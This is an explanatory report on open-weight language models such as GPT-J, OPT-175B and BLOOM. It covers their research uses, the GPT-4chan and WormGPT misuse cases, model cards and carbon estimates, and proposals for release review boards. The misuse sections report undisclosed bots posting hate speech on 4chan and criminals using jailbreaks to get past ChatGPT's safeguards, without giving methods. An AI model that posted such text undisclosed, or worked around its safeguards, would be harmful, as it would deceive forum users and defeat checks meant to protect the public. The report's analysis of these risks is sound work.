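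GPT-J's weights were useful but less often essential. Meng and colleagues had developed causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and used GPT-J to show that it worked on a larger model. Burns and colleagues studied six models, including GPT-J, which did not produce the strongest results. Hase and colleagues relied on GPT-J most, but they found the same result in GPT-2 XL. Without GPT-J, much of this research would probably have gone ahead on smaller models, with more doubt about whether the results held for larger ones.

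GPT-NeoX-20B appears in fewer of these studies, usually as an additional test. It was harder to run and often behaved like the smaller models. Meng and colleagues found similar causal traces in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, which is some evidence against Connor Leahy's claim that safety research needed models larger than GPT-2. The effect of number frequency supports his claim, since it emerged only in the larger Pythia models.

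Openness was most useful for checking results. Hase and colleagues repeated the ROME experiments on the same model and showed that one of the conclusions drawn from them was wrong. They worked at Google, which had larger models of its own, but used a volunteer project's model that every reader could also download.

The research produced methods for examining models' internals, and good reasons to distrust the first interpretation of what those methods show. It did not produce a way to make a model safe. Anthropic, which has far more resources, later ran into a similar limit. Its interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that completely explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

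The logit lens, which nostalgebraist invented using GPT-2, was an early attempt to translate a model's internal activity into text. Researchers are still developing tools for this, and forum posts about newer ones still link to the logit lens, though it is much simpler. EleutherAI's models became relevant to this work later, when the lens failed on GPT-Neo and researchers had to find out why.

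## What harm was done with the released models?

EleutherAI's licence let anyone use GPT-J for almost any purpose, and two cases of misuse became widely known. In 2022 a YouTuber used a version of it to post tens of thousands of messages on a hate-filled message board. The evidence for this is good, although most of the numbers come from the YouTuber himself. In 2023 a programmer sold cybercriminals a chatbot called WormGPT, which he said ran on GPT-J. There is little other evidence that it did, and nobody knows how many attacks it helped with, if any.

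### The harms people expected

Between 2019 and 2022, developers and their critics warned mostly about disinformation, spam, fraud, abusive text, malware and leaks of private data. OpenAI first designed its rules and monitoring to catch misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model, but the misuse it found was more varied. It also worried at first about long fake articles, and later came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be more dangerous.

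| Expected harm | Released models | OpenAI's API, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | No well-known campaign | OpenAI's main worry at first; it gave no count of cases |
| Spam and fraud | WormGPT, which its seller said ran on GPT-J | Promotions for dubious medical products |
| Abuse and hate speech | More than 30,000 posts by GPT-4chan | Role-play of racist fantasies |
| Malware | WormGPT's seller promised it | OpenAI expected it but described no cases |
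| Leaks of private data | Models recited training text in laboratory tests | OpenAI did not discuss it |

Laboratory tests show what a model can do, but not how people use it. OPT-175B produced toxic text in Meta's tests, and GPT-J reproduced passages from the Pile. But anyone looking for personal details in the Pile could have searched the published text directly.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos explaining AI research, spent about three months on a project he called GPT-4chan. He fine-tuned GPT-J on 3.3 million threads from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The threads dated from 2016 to 2019, and other researchers had already published the collection.

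Kilcher then set nine bots to post on the same board for 24 hours without disclosing that they were bots. By his count, they wrote about 15,000 messages, more than 10% of the board's posts that day. A Vice article, copied in the AI Incident Database's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), gives these figures. According to the essay *Automated Trolling*, users took a few days to tell the bots from government infiltrators, whose presence they constantly suspect. Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back, and the total passed 30,000 messages.

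He revealed the experiment in a video on 3 June 2022. He also put the model on Hugging Face, with a demo that anyone could try and a written warning that it would probably produce hate speech. He kept back the code that did the posting. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student, published the fullest account in The Gradient (2022). Hugging Face responded in stages:

1. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when it had no working feature for restricting downloads. An employee later said that it should probably have asked him to wait.
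2. After complaints, Hugging Face kept the model available but disabled the demo. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought researchers could learn from the model.
3. The company rushed out a feature for gated access and applied it to GPT-4chan.
4. It then blocked all downloads.

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. Another participant pointed out that the weights were a greater danger than the demo, because someone who had them could generate and post messages automatically. Disabling the demo did little to prevent this. By the time Hugging Face blocked downloads, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere.

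On 21 June, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including Kurenkov, Joelle Pineau of Meta and Miles Brundage of OpenAI. The statement accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as detecting it. It objected to Kilcher secretly posting the output on a public forum but did not criticise EleutherAI for releasing GPT-J, so people whose employers had very different release policies could sign it.

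### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He argued that nobody on such a toxic board had suffered from a few more posts in the same style. He had also limited the number of posts, and he said the model was hard to aim at a particular target. He asked critics for a concrete example of harm that GPT-2 or GPT-J could not have caused.

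Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, replied that Kilcher had experimented on users of a forum popular with teenagers without their consent. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, thought that asking for proof of harm missed the point, because the harm was easy to foresee. Others compared the bots to air pollution or passive smoking, where one person's illness can't be traced to one source. This comparison explains how the bots could have done harm without an identifiable victim, but not how much harm they did. The clearest harm to an identifiable person came from human users, who sent Oakden-Rayner transphobic messages after she criticised the project. Kilcher condemned the messages.

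Kilcher also reported, as a research result, that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA*, the test built around common misconceptions. Kurenkov was not impressed, because all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, having learned the misconceptions. Fine-tuning may have made GPT-4chan forget some of these and answer more randomly, which would raise its score. In the version with written answers, an irrelevant reply can count as truthful. Kilcher told Vice that his results had exposed weaknesses in existing tests, which is a more defensible claim than that the model was truthful. He could have shown this without running the bots or releasing the weights to the public.

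Fortune (2022) quotes another defence, that the experiment started a discussion about the consequences of AI systems interacting with users. It did, but a disclosed experiment with willing participants could have done the same.

### Marginal risk

Kilcher's demand for a harm that other models could not cause raises the question of marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do:

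marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes harm from human trolls, simple scripts, older models and commercial APIs.

The bots probably added little harm on the 4chan board. If their 15,000 posts were more than 10% of the day's total, other users wrote fewer than 135,000, many of them just as hateful. The same bots could have done much more damage on a forum for teenagers with an illness, where such messages are rare. Kilcher noted that most websites require users to log in, which would have stopped his method of posting. On those sites, getting enough accounts may be harder for a troll than writing enough messages.

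The result also depends on the comparison. Kilcher compared GPT-4chan with GPT-J, so he counted only the effect of his own release, not the effect of releasing GPT-J. His release saved other people the work of fine-tuning, which Kurenkov thought would help someone who could program but knew little about AI. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who had tried the demo, told Vice that Kilcher had to use GPT-J because GPT-3's safeguards would have prevented him from building such a bot. He could still have used GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, though the results would probably have been less convincing.

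If each new open model is slightly more useful to trolls than the last, the total risk keeps growing. But developers who compare their model only with the previous one can each truthfully report a small increase in risk.

### WormGPT

WormGPT went on sale on cybercrime forums in June 2023. Its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. The security company SlashNext tested it that July and found it wrote a persuasive fraudulent email. SlashNext described the service as based on GPT-J in a report quoted by Security Affairs.

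WormGPT's creator told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used the six-billion-parameter GPT-J since its launch, but he declined to discuss where its models came from. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* describes it only as "purportedly" based on GPT-J. Researchers at Indiana University paid for access so they could examine the service, but never received it (Lin, Liao and colleagues, *Malla*, 2024). GPT-J is a plausible basis for WormGPT because it was free and had no safeguards to remove, but the public evidence does not confirm that WormGPT used it.

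Sellers in this market also had reason to exaggerate. Lin and colleagues studied 14 such services and found that four (BadGPT, XXXGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT) ran on OpenAI's models, so customers who thought they were buying a special criminal model were getting an ordinary commercial one.

The evidence of WormGPT's effect is weaker still. Lin and colleagues traced 84 cryptocurrency payments to its seller, worth $28,325 in total, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The creator claimed about 200 paying customers. Both figures could be right, because some customers may have paid earlier or by other means. But income is a poor measure of harm when buyers may have received nothing. Forum users complained of paying without getting access, and some called the service a scam. Sophos writes that it is unknown how much WormGPT helped any real attack.

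The seller announced WormGPT's closure in August 2023 and blamed media attention. He wrote that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. He had a motive to play down the product, because he was trying to shed his criminal image. But the Indiana findings support his claim, since several of his competitors were already using OpenAI's models. If criminals could bypass the safeguards of a stronger model, GPT-J added little to what they could do.

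An open model still gives such a seller one advantage, because its developer cannot withdraw it. When OpenAI retired two of its older models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working, but neither OpenAI nor EleutherAI could have shut down a service running on its owner's copy of GPT-J. A licence like BLOOM's, which bans deception and unlabelled machine-generated text, might have deterred Kilcher, who worked under his own name, but it would hardly have deterred someone advertising a tool for crime.

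Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* found criminal shops selling three versions of WormGPT after the original service's announced closure. Later reports about "WormGPT" may therefore concern products unrelated to GPT-J.

### What criminals discussed

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) analysed posts on Dread, a criminal forum, by stage of fraud. In the 58 months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, posts about carrying out fraud and collecting the money didn't mention AI, even though GPT-J was free to download for the last 17 of those months. Posts about tools and techniques used some AI vocabulary, so members were interested in AI before they put it to use.

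Even after ChatGPT's release, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the four forums it studied, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a similar period. Members had produced a few pieces of malware with AI, none of them new or sophisticated. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* reports that criminals seem to have given up training their own models.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts from over 15 years. It found that criminals mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than ones made for crime. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already use ready-made scripts. The main effects were on search-engine fraud, social media bots and some romance scams, which criminals had already largely automated.

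These findings suggest that open models made little difference to cybercrime in their first years. But Hughes and colleagues also found evidence that safeguards on AI products were limiting new harms. If so, a capable model without safeguards would remove an obstacle for criminals. GPT-J had no safeguards but was not very capable, which may be why criminals preferred to get round the safeguards on better models.

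### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

OpenAI stopped hundreds of people misusing its API, while only two cases involving GPT-J became well known. People did not necessarily misuse the API more, since OpenAI could watch for abuse on its own servers but nobody could see what people did with downloaded weights. OpenAI's experience is therefore one of the better guides to what some GPT-J users probably tried, although running GPT-J took more skill and equipment than using an API.

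A lack of reported harm is stronger evidence that none occurred when people would have been likely to notice it. For example, someone might initially think there is a 50% chance that criminals ran a large fraud campaign with GPT-J. If such a campaign would have come to light 90% of the time, hearing of none lowers the probability to about 9%. If it would have come to light only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%.

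Ordinary spam and fraud are hard to trace to a released model. Someone has to notice the message, realise that a machine wrote it and then work out which model. Stella Biderman told the US Senate forum that recognising machine-written text was unreliable in 2023. 4chan users spotted Kilcher's bots because they posted so much, but according to Kurenkov nobody brought up language models. Both well-known cases became public because someone wanted attention, Kilcher for his video and WormGPT's creator for his product, whereas a careful spammer would have avoided it.

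The early record is better evidence that no disaster occurred, because people would have noticed one whatever its cause. It does not settle whether stronger models would cause harm, because GPT-J could write a scam email but was far too weak to carry out a cyberattack. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold API access, but said the tools gave them no new capability (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

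## What did model cards, datasheets and carbon reports tell outsiders?

Outsiders could seldom see how people used the released models, but they could read what the developers disclosed about making them. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience described their training text in detail and published estimates of the carbon emissions from training. Some disclosures were precise enough for readers to find mistakes in them. One disclosure, about a collection of books, also gave authors evidence for a lawsuit.

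### What the two documents ask

Datasheets and model cards both date from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues based datasheets for datasets on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with their components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*.

A datasheet is a long questionnaire in seven parts, covering why someone created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned it, what people may use it for, how they can get it, and who maintains it. Several questions concern the people whose data the dataset contains, including whether the collectors told them, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw consent.

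A model card is much shorter, usually a page or two. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists nine sections, including the model's intended use, training and test data, scores and any ethical concerns. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report scores separately for different groups of people. One of their two examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, where a good average score could hide poor results for, say, older people.

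Model cards suit general language models less well, because these models have no single use and no obvious list of groups to test. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, so readers have to take it on trust.

### What the developers disclosed

In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answered many of the questions separately for each of the dataset's 22 sources. They admitted that nobody could search every text, so personal details might appear in unexpected places. Black and colleagues published the full list of settings for GPT-NeoX-20B but reported no tests of bias or toxicity, though outsiders could run such tests themselves.

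Meta did the reverse with OPT-175B. It tested bias and toxicity at length but filled in its datasheet carelessly. The question of whether the dataset relates to people appears twice on the form. Zhang and colleagues first answered that some documents do, such as news articles. The second time they answered "No", and they marked the questions about notice and consent as not applicable. The first answer was right, since the text included a large collection of Reddit conversations. Asked whether anything about the dataset could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, they wrote that their method "paves a way for building a scalable infrastructure for mining datasets". They were more candid in the model card, where they warned of bias, repetitive text and invented facts.

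BigScience could not publish all of BLOOM's training text, but Le Scao and colleagues describe online tools that let outsiders explore the whole collection without downloading it. These tools were a useful compromise between releasing all the training text, as EleutherAI did, and refusing to distribute the assembled text, as Meta did.

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources of training text | 22 | 5 datasets, including parts of the Pile | 498 datasets |
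| Could outsiders download the text? | Yes | No, but most of the original datasets were public | 223 of the 498 datasets |
| Bias or toxicity tests in the paper | None | Several | Stereotypes in English and French |
| Electricity for the final training run | 44 MWh | Not stated | 433 MWh |

### Books3 and the price of naming a source

Biderman and colleagues wrote that Books3, a collection of 196,640 books in the Pile, came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. They suggested that people could use it for "copyright enforcement checks".

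In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta over LLaMA. Meta had named Books3 among LLaMA's sources, and the plaintiffs' lawyers used EleutherAI's description of Books3 to trace it to Bibliotik. In August a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, got the website that hosted Books3 to take it down. Other copies survived, but researchers repeating a study of the complete Pile could no longer get the dataset from its original host. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta, though he suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales might win similar cases.

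Secrecy did not protect other companies from lawsuits. Authors also sued OpenAI, but they had to guess what was in its book collections because the GPT-3 paper had called them only "Books1" and "Books2". Comparing the two cases gives developers a reason to disclose less. Biderman later argued that the lawsuits had done little to change where companies got their text and had made them much more secretive about it.

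EleutherAI responded by working with several partners on the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text released in June 2025. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of that size. Developers could therefore have matched those 2023 models without using pirated books. Openly licensed text may not be enough for today's largest models, which need far more data. Licence labels can also be wrong, because people sometimes post work that isn't theirs to license.

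### Why BLOOM's training emitted less carbon than OPT-175B's

The standard estimate of training emissions has two steps:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour of electricity, with other gases converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) multiplied the energy used to train BLOOM by the carbon intensity of the French grid. Training took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on processors rated at 400 watts, or 433 MWh. At about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, they estimated emissions of 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

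For OPT-175B, "Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" lists 324 MWh and 231 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which gives 75 tonnes. This matches Meta's own estimate but does not independently confirm it. Zhang and colleagues published the 75 tonnes without an energy figure, and dividing 75 tonnes by 231 grams per kilowatt-hour gives about 324 MWh.

The table shows what each run would have emitted on a different grid.

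| Electricity supply | BLOOM (433 MWh) | OPT-175B (324 MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| France, 57 g/kWh | **25 tonnes** | 18 tonnes |
| OPT-175B's grid, 231 g/kWh | 100 tonnes | **75 tonnes** |
| US average, 385 g/kWh | 167 tonnes | 125 tonnes |

BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT-175B but emitted a third as much carbon, because it was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear. BigScience trained it there because it had a public grant for a French supercomputer. On the same grid, BLOOM would have emitted more than OPT-175B. To compare the two fairly, Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) estimates their emissions as if both had been trained on the average US grid, and adds some energy for running the data centre.

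Cleaner electricity also helps explain Meta's claim that OPT-175B had one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint. According to figures that Luccioni and colleagues collected, OPT-175B used about a quarter as much energy as GPT-3. The rest of the reduction came from a grid with about half the carbon intensity.

Outsiders who don't know where a developer trained a model can badly misjudge its emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80. It attributes the error to its assumptions about location and electricity.

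### Idle machines, hardware and failed runs

The 24.7 tonnes cover only the GPUs' rated power. To find out what else used electricity, Luccioni and colleagues measured the relevant part of the Jean Zay supercomputer in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. Over the whole run, the first two amounts together came to 257 MWh of electricity and 14.6 tonnes of emissions.

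Manufacturing the hardware also causes emissions. Luccioni and colleagues assumed 2,500 kilograms for each server and 150 for each GPU, spread these emissions over six years of use, and attributed 11.2 tonnes to BLOOM for its share of that use. Nvidia did not publish a figure for its GPUs, so the 150 kilograms is a low estimate from outside the company.

These additions bring the total to 50.5 tonnes, but Le Scao and colleagues put it at 81 tonnes in the main BLOOM paper, with nearly all of the difference in one row.

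| Source of emissions | Luccioni and colleagues | Le Scao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Making the hardware | 11.2 tonnes | 11 tonnes |
| GPUs during training | 24.7 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Idle servers, network and cooling | 14.6 tonnes | 45 tonnes |
| Total | 50.5 tonnes | 81 tonnes |

Le Scao and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 45 tonnes. Emitting that much on the French grid would take about 790 MWh, or a constant 280 kilowatts for the length of the run. The whole system drew only 200 kilowatts even while it was training BLOOM, so the lower total of 50.5 tonnes is more believable. Luccioni and colleagues had already given that total in the version they posted in November 2022, so it was not a later correction.

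Even 50.5 tonnes may be slightly too high. The calculation uses the GPUs' combined rated power of about 154 kilowatts, but training added only 109 kilowatts to the measured load. If a load of 200 kilowatts was typical of the whole run, electricity caused about 32 tonnes of emissions instead of 39, and the total falls to about 43 tonnes.

BigScience's computing used 1,163 MWh in total and emitted 66 tonnes from GPU use alone. BLOOM's final run accounted for only 37% of this, and the 104-billion-parameter trial that kept diverging accounted for 15 tonnes. Luccioni and colleagues give 124 tonnes for the whole project once they include hardware and idle power, but they seem to have added the extra 73 tonnes to the 50.5 for BLOOM's final run rather than to the project's 66. The corrected total would be about 140 tonnes.

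Meta's figure of 75 tonnes of carbon emissions for OPT-175B leaves out similar items. The 324 MWh attributed to training would run the model's 992 GPUs for 34 days at 400 watts each, but training lasted 63 days. Zhang and colleagues estimated that emissions were roughly twice as high with downtime and experiments included.

Luccioni and colleagues also measured the energy use and emissions of running BLOOM after training. For about 18 days, they tracked a server with 16 GPUs that answered 230,768 requests. It used 914 kilowatt-hours, or about 4 watt-hours per request, and roughly three quarters of that energy was used to keep the model in memory. On an American grid, the server emitted about 19 kilograms of CO2 equivalent a day. At that rate, one server would take three and a half years to match the 24.7 tonnes from training, but a popular service runs many servers.

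Later researchers built on this work. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) follows BLOOM's wider accounting and adds water use, and *LLMCarbon* (2023) presents a tool for predicting a model's emissions before training.

### GPT-NeoX-20B's measurements

EleutherAI tracked its energy use during the GPT-NeoX-20B project. Black and colleagues wanted to test a widely quoted estimate that put an earlier language project's carbon emissions at 284 tonnes, a figure the media often treated as typical of the field. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took 43.92 MWh, and tests and smaller experiments brought the total to 66.24 MWh. The electricity came from Illinois, where coal and gas supplied more than 60% of it, and generating it emitted 479 grams per kilowatt-hour. The whole project emitted 31.7 tonnes, about a tenth of the earlier estimate. Black and colleagues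 pointed out that the comparison was not direct, because the earlier project had searched through many model designs.

The same passage gives the total as "just under 35 metric tons". This is probably a unit error, since 31.7 metric tons is about 35 US short tons.

GPT-NeoX-20B's final run alone emitted about 21 tonnes of carbon, nearly as much as BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes, while using a tenth of the electricity.

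EleutherAI's figure works out to 250 watts per GPU. If the team had multiplied GPU hours by rated power, as Luccioni and colleagues did for BLOOM, it would have reported about 70 MWh. The GPUs may have drawn well below their rated power, or the tracking may have missed part of the servers' consumption. Black and colleagues do not describe their method in enough detail to tell.

### Do people complete and read these documents?

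*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers usually described training but were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, which took the most work in the releases covered here. When the researchers wrote detailed cards for popular models that had poor ones, downloads rose moderately. The rise suggests that some people noticed the cards, but it doesn't show that anyone read the warnings or changed their plans because of them.

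The people with the most at stake may be the least likely to read these documents. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output. A Reddit user whose posts helped train OPT-175B, for instance, had little reason to read the appendix of a research paper.

The clearest evidence that outsiders used these reports comes from other researchers. Meta's LLaMA team could recalculate BLOOM's emissions for a different grid because Luccioni and colleagues had published the GPU-hours, power and carbon intensity separately instead of giving only a total.

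### Transparency since 2023

Stanford researchers and their colleagues grade developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the first edition, in October 2023, Meta's Llama 2 scored highest, with 54 out of 100. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, was second with 53.

The index's average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, Meta 31, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The index had changed some of its questions and added companies, so the fall does not reflect only a change in companies' behaviour. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about their flagship models' energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

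Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers must use the official template to name large public datasets and the main websites they collected text from, but they don't have to list individual works. A developer who trained on a large public collection like Books3 would normally have to name it.

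Developers must also document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but they give this to regulators on request and need not publish it. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still need the summary of training content. A small open project today therefore has to reveal the kind of information that caused trouble for EleutherAI's dataset, while a large company can keep its energy figures from the public.

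Some large developers have published energy or emissions figures voluntarily, but they choose what to count. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 reports 11,390 tonnes of emissions from training based on local electricity supplies, and zero after counting the company's purchases of renewable energy. Luccioni and colleagues left carbon offsets out of their total for BLOOM.

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining the calculation. Two months later Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. That is far below BLOOM's 4 watt-hours, partly because a busy service can answer many people at once. However, a median gives little information about the longest and most energy-intensive requests, and Google did not say how much energy training Gemini took. The French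 company Mistral estimated that its Large 2 model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions by January 2025, but this figure combined training with 18 months of use, so outsiders cannot compare the model's training emissions with BLOOM's.

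## What community norms and review boards were proposed for releasing models?

In early 2022 each developer decided for itself how much of a model to release. Policies ranged from free downloads at EleutherAI to papers without models at Google and DeepMind. Several people and organisations proposed ways to coordinate these decisions. Four researchers at Stanford University made the most detailed proposal, for an independent board that would advise developers on requests for access.

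### Why separate decisions were a problem

Once one developer publishes a model's weights, other developers achieve much less by withholding similar ones. Suppose ten developers have similar models, and each independently has a 10% chance of deciding that release is safe:

probability that at least one releases = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If ten developers can each release a model, the least cautious one decides for everyone, even if the other nine think the release is a mistake. One open developer is also enough to give every researcher a model, so this is a problem only if the model is dangerous.

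In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (May 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons for developers to coordinate. A single unsafe release could harm people everywhere, and developers who did not share what they learned would each have to rediscover the same harms. They wanted a procedure in place before stronger models arrived, but did not claim that existing models were too dangerous to publish.

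Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, made the point more strongly a month later on the CS224U Podcast (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He objected less to any particular decision than to the lack of legitimacy when one organisation makes a decision that affects everyone, and he compared this to countries acting alone on the climate. The comparison fits published weights better than an API, because the developer can shut an API down.

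### Four questions about a release

Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean giving outside researchers access, and excluded commercial products. They broke each release down into four questions. The examples in the table come from the models covered earlier.

| Question | Main choices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Answers the developer produces on request, an API or the weights; also papers, code, training data and computing time | Meta released OPT's training code but not its assembled training text |
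| To whom? | Trusted colleagues, approved applicants or the public | Meta approved applicants for OPT-175B |
| When? | After a safety test, after a set time, or once similar models exist | OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months |
| How? | Ways for users to report faults and for developers to announce changes | BLOOM's licence asks users to try to run the latest version |

They also counted a paper as a release, citing Connor Leahy's argument that a detailed description can be enough for a rich organisation to reproduce a model. But they added that a paper is seldom enough in practice, and pointed to Meta's logbook as evidence of how much else a team has to work out.

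### How the board would work

The Foundation Models Review Board would handle requests in five steps:

1. A developer publishes a call for proposals, listing the models on offer and the research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher sends a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals, the type of access needed, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, one of them from the developer. They judge its scientific merit, its importance and its ethics statement, and can question the researcher.
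4. The board's chairs recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer then makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The board would include people from universities, companies and civil society, with knowledge of the technology and its social effects. Liang and colleagues thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board with no developers might achieve little. They did not say how many members it would have, who would appoint them or who would fund it.

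They expected norms to grow out of individual decisions, as case law does. That works only if outsiders can read the decisions. The team recommended openness by default, but let the board decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and names.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 paper by Stanford researchers, suggested that universities could set an example by auditing models and creating ethics review boards.

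### An imagined request to study memorisation

Suppose a company has a 175-billion-parameter model that outsiders can use only through an API, and the company's call for proposals lists memorisation as a priority. A university researcher has found that GPT-J's internal activations differ depending on whether it reproduces a passage from the Pile or generates new text. She wants to know whether this holds for a much larger model.

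The applicant asks for the weights, a computing budget and a sample of the training text, which she needs to tell whether the model is repeating that text or making something up. In her ethics statement, she acknowledges that the model might reproduce someone's address, and she promises to store such output securely and publish only totals.

The chairs assign the proposal to a machine learning professor, a privacy specialist from a charity and the company's representative. The professor asks the applicant why the API is not enough. She replies that she could use it to count recited passages but not to examine the calculations behind them. The company's representative worries that the weights will leak, so the reviewers suggest that the applicant work on the company's servers, which Liang and colleagues expressly allowed. She revises the proposal, and the chairs recommend approval.

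Under the Stanford plan, a company could still refuse a researcher access to its model against the board's advice. The public would learn that it had done so, but the researcher could not appeal. Liang and colleagues expected the discussion itself to change some developers' minds.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, had published broader advice a year earlier. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations for three groups:

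- Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it took, and discuss those consequences with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review risks early in a project and praise people who point them out.
- Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and send risky papers to a separate panel of experts from several fields.

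Meta cited these guidelines when it published OPT-175B's logbook. The request for computing figures has a security purpose as well as an environmental one, because the figures help others estimate what a malicious group would have to spend to train a similar model.

The separate panel could recommend removing details from a paper, publishing in stages or giving code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI warned conferences against judging a paper solely by the dangers its authors had listed, since that would give authors a reason to hide the worst ones. A conference has power only over people who want to publish there, so this system would not have stopped Yandex from uploading YaLM-100B, which came without a research paper.

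The organisation also suggested exploring an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. That board once recommended removing parts of some research before publication, then changed its mind after the scientists revised their manuscript, so it is unknown whether they would have followed the original advice. An AI board with no legal power would also be unsure whether researchers would follow its advice.

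### Toby Shevlane's structured access

The Stanford board might send a researcher the model's weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued instead for keeping the weights on servers the developer controls and letting people use the model remotely, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

His argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who shares only part of the information cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because users either know too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the final code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the full chatbot. With remote access, people can use the tool without receiving the information needed to copy it.

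Shevlane describes two kinds of control. Use controls decide who may use the model and for what, through screening, monitoring, limits on the number of requests, and filters. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from removing those controls or building their own version of the model. Both kinds are weak when the model runs on a user's own computer and stronger when it runs on the developer's server.

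Shevlane accepted that researchers need more than a model's text output. A researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could get deeper access through a special interface. Much of the work on GPT-J might have been possible this way. Causal tracing, for instance, saves and replaces activations, and a remote interface could allow this. But the developer would have to build that feature, and Shevlane left open how much detail the interface could reveal before someone could copy the model.

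Small groups might be unable to afford such a service, so he proposed a shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access", that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could do what with them. This resembles the Stanford board, except that the platform would hold the weights and so could enforce its decisions, while the Stanford board could only advise.

Critics could object that remote access concentrates power in the companies that run the servers. Shevlane answered that publishing weights lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it. He also doubted that the least powerful people would gain most from unrestricted access, since, for example, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software on their boss. He suggested that governments set rules for access and require companies to admit outside researchers. Without such rules,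 the company still decides who gets access, so his answer depends on institutions that did not exist when he wrote.

### The companies' joint principles

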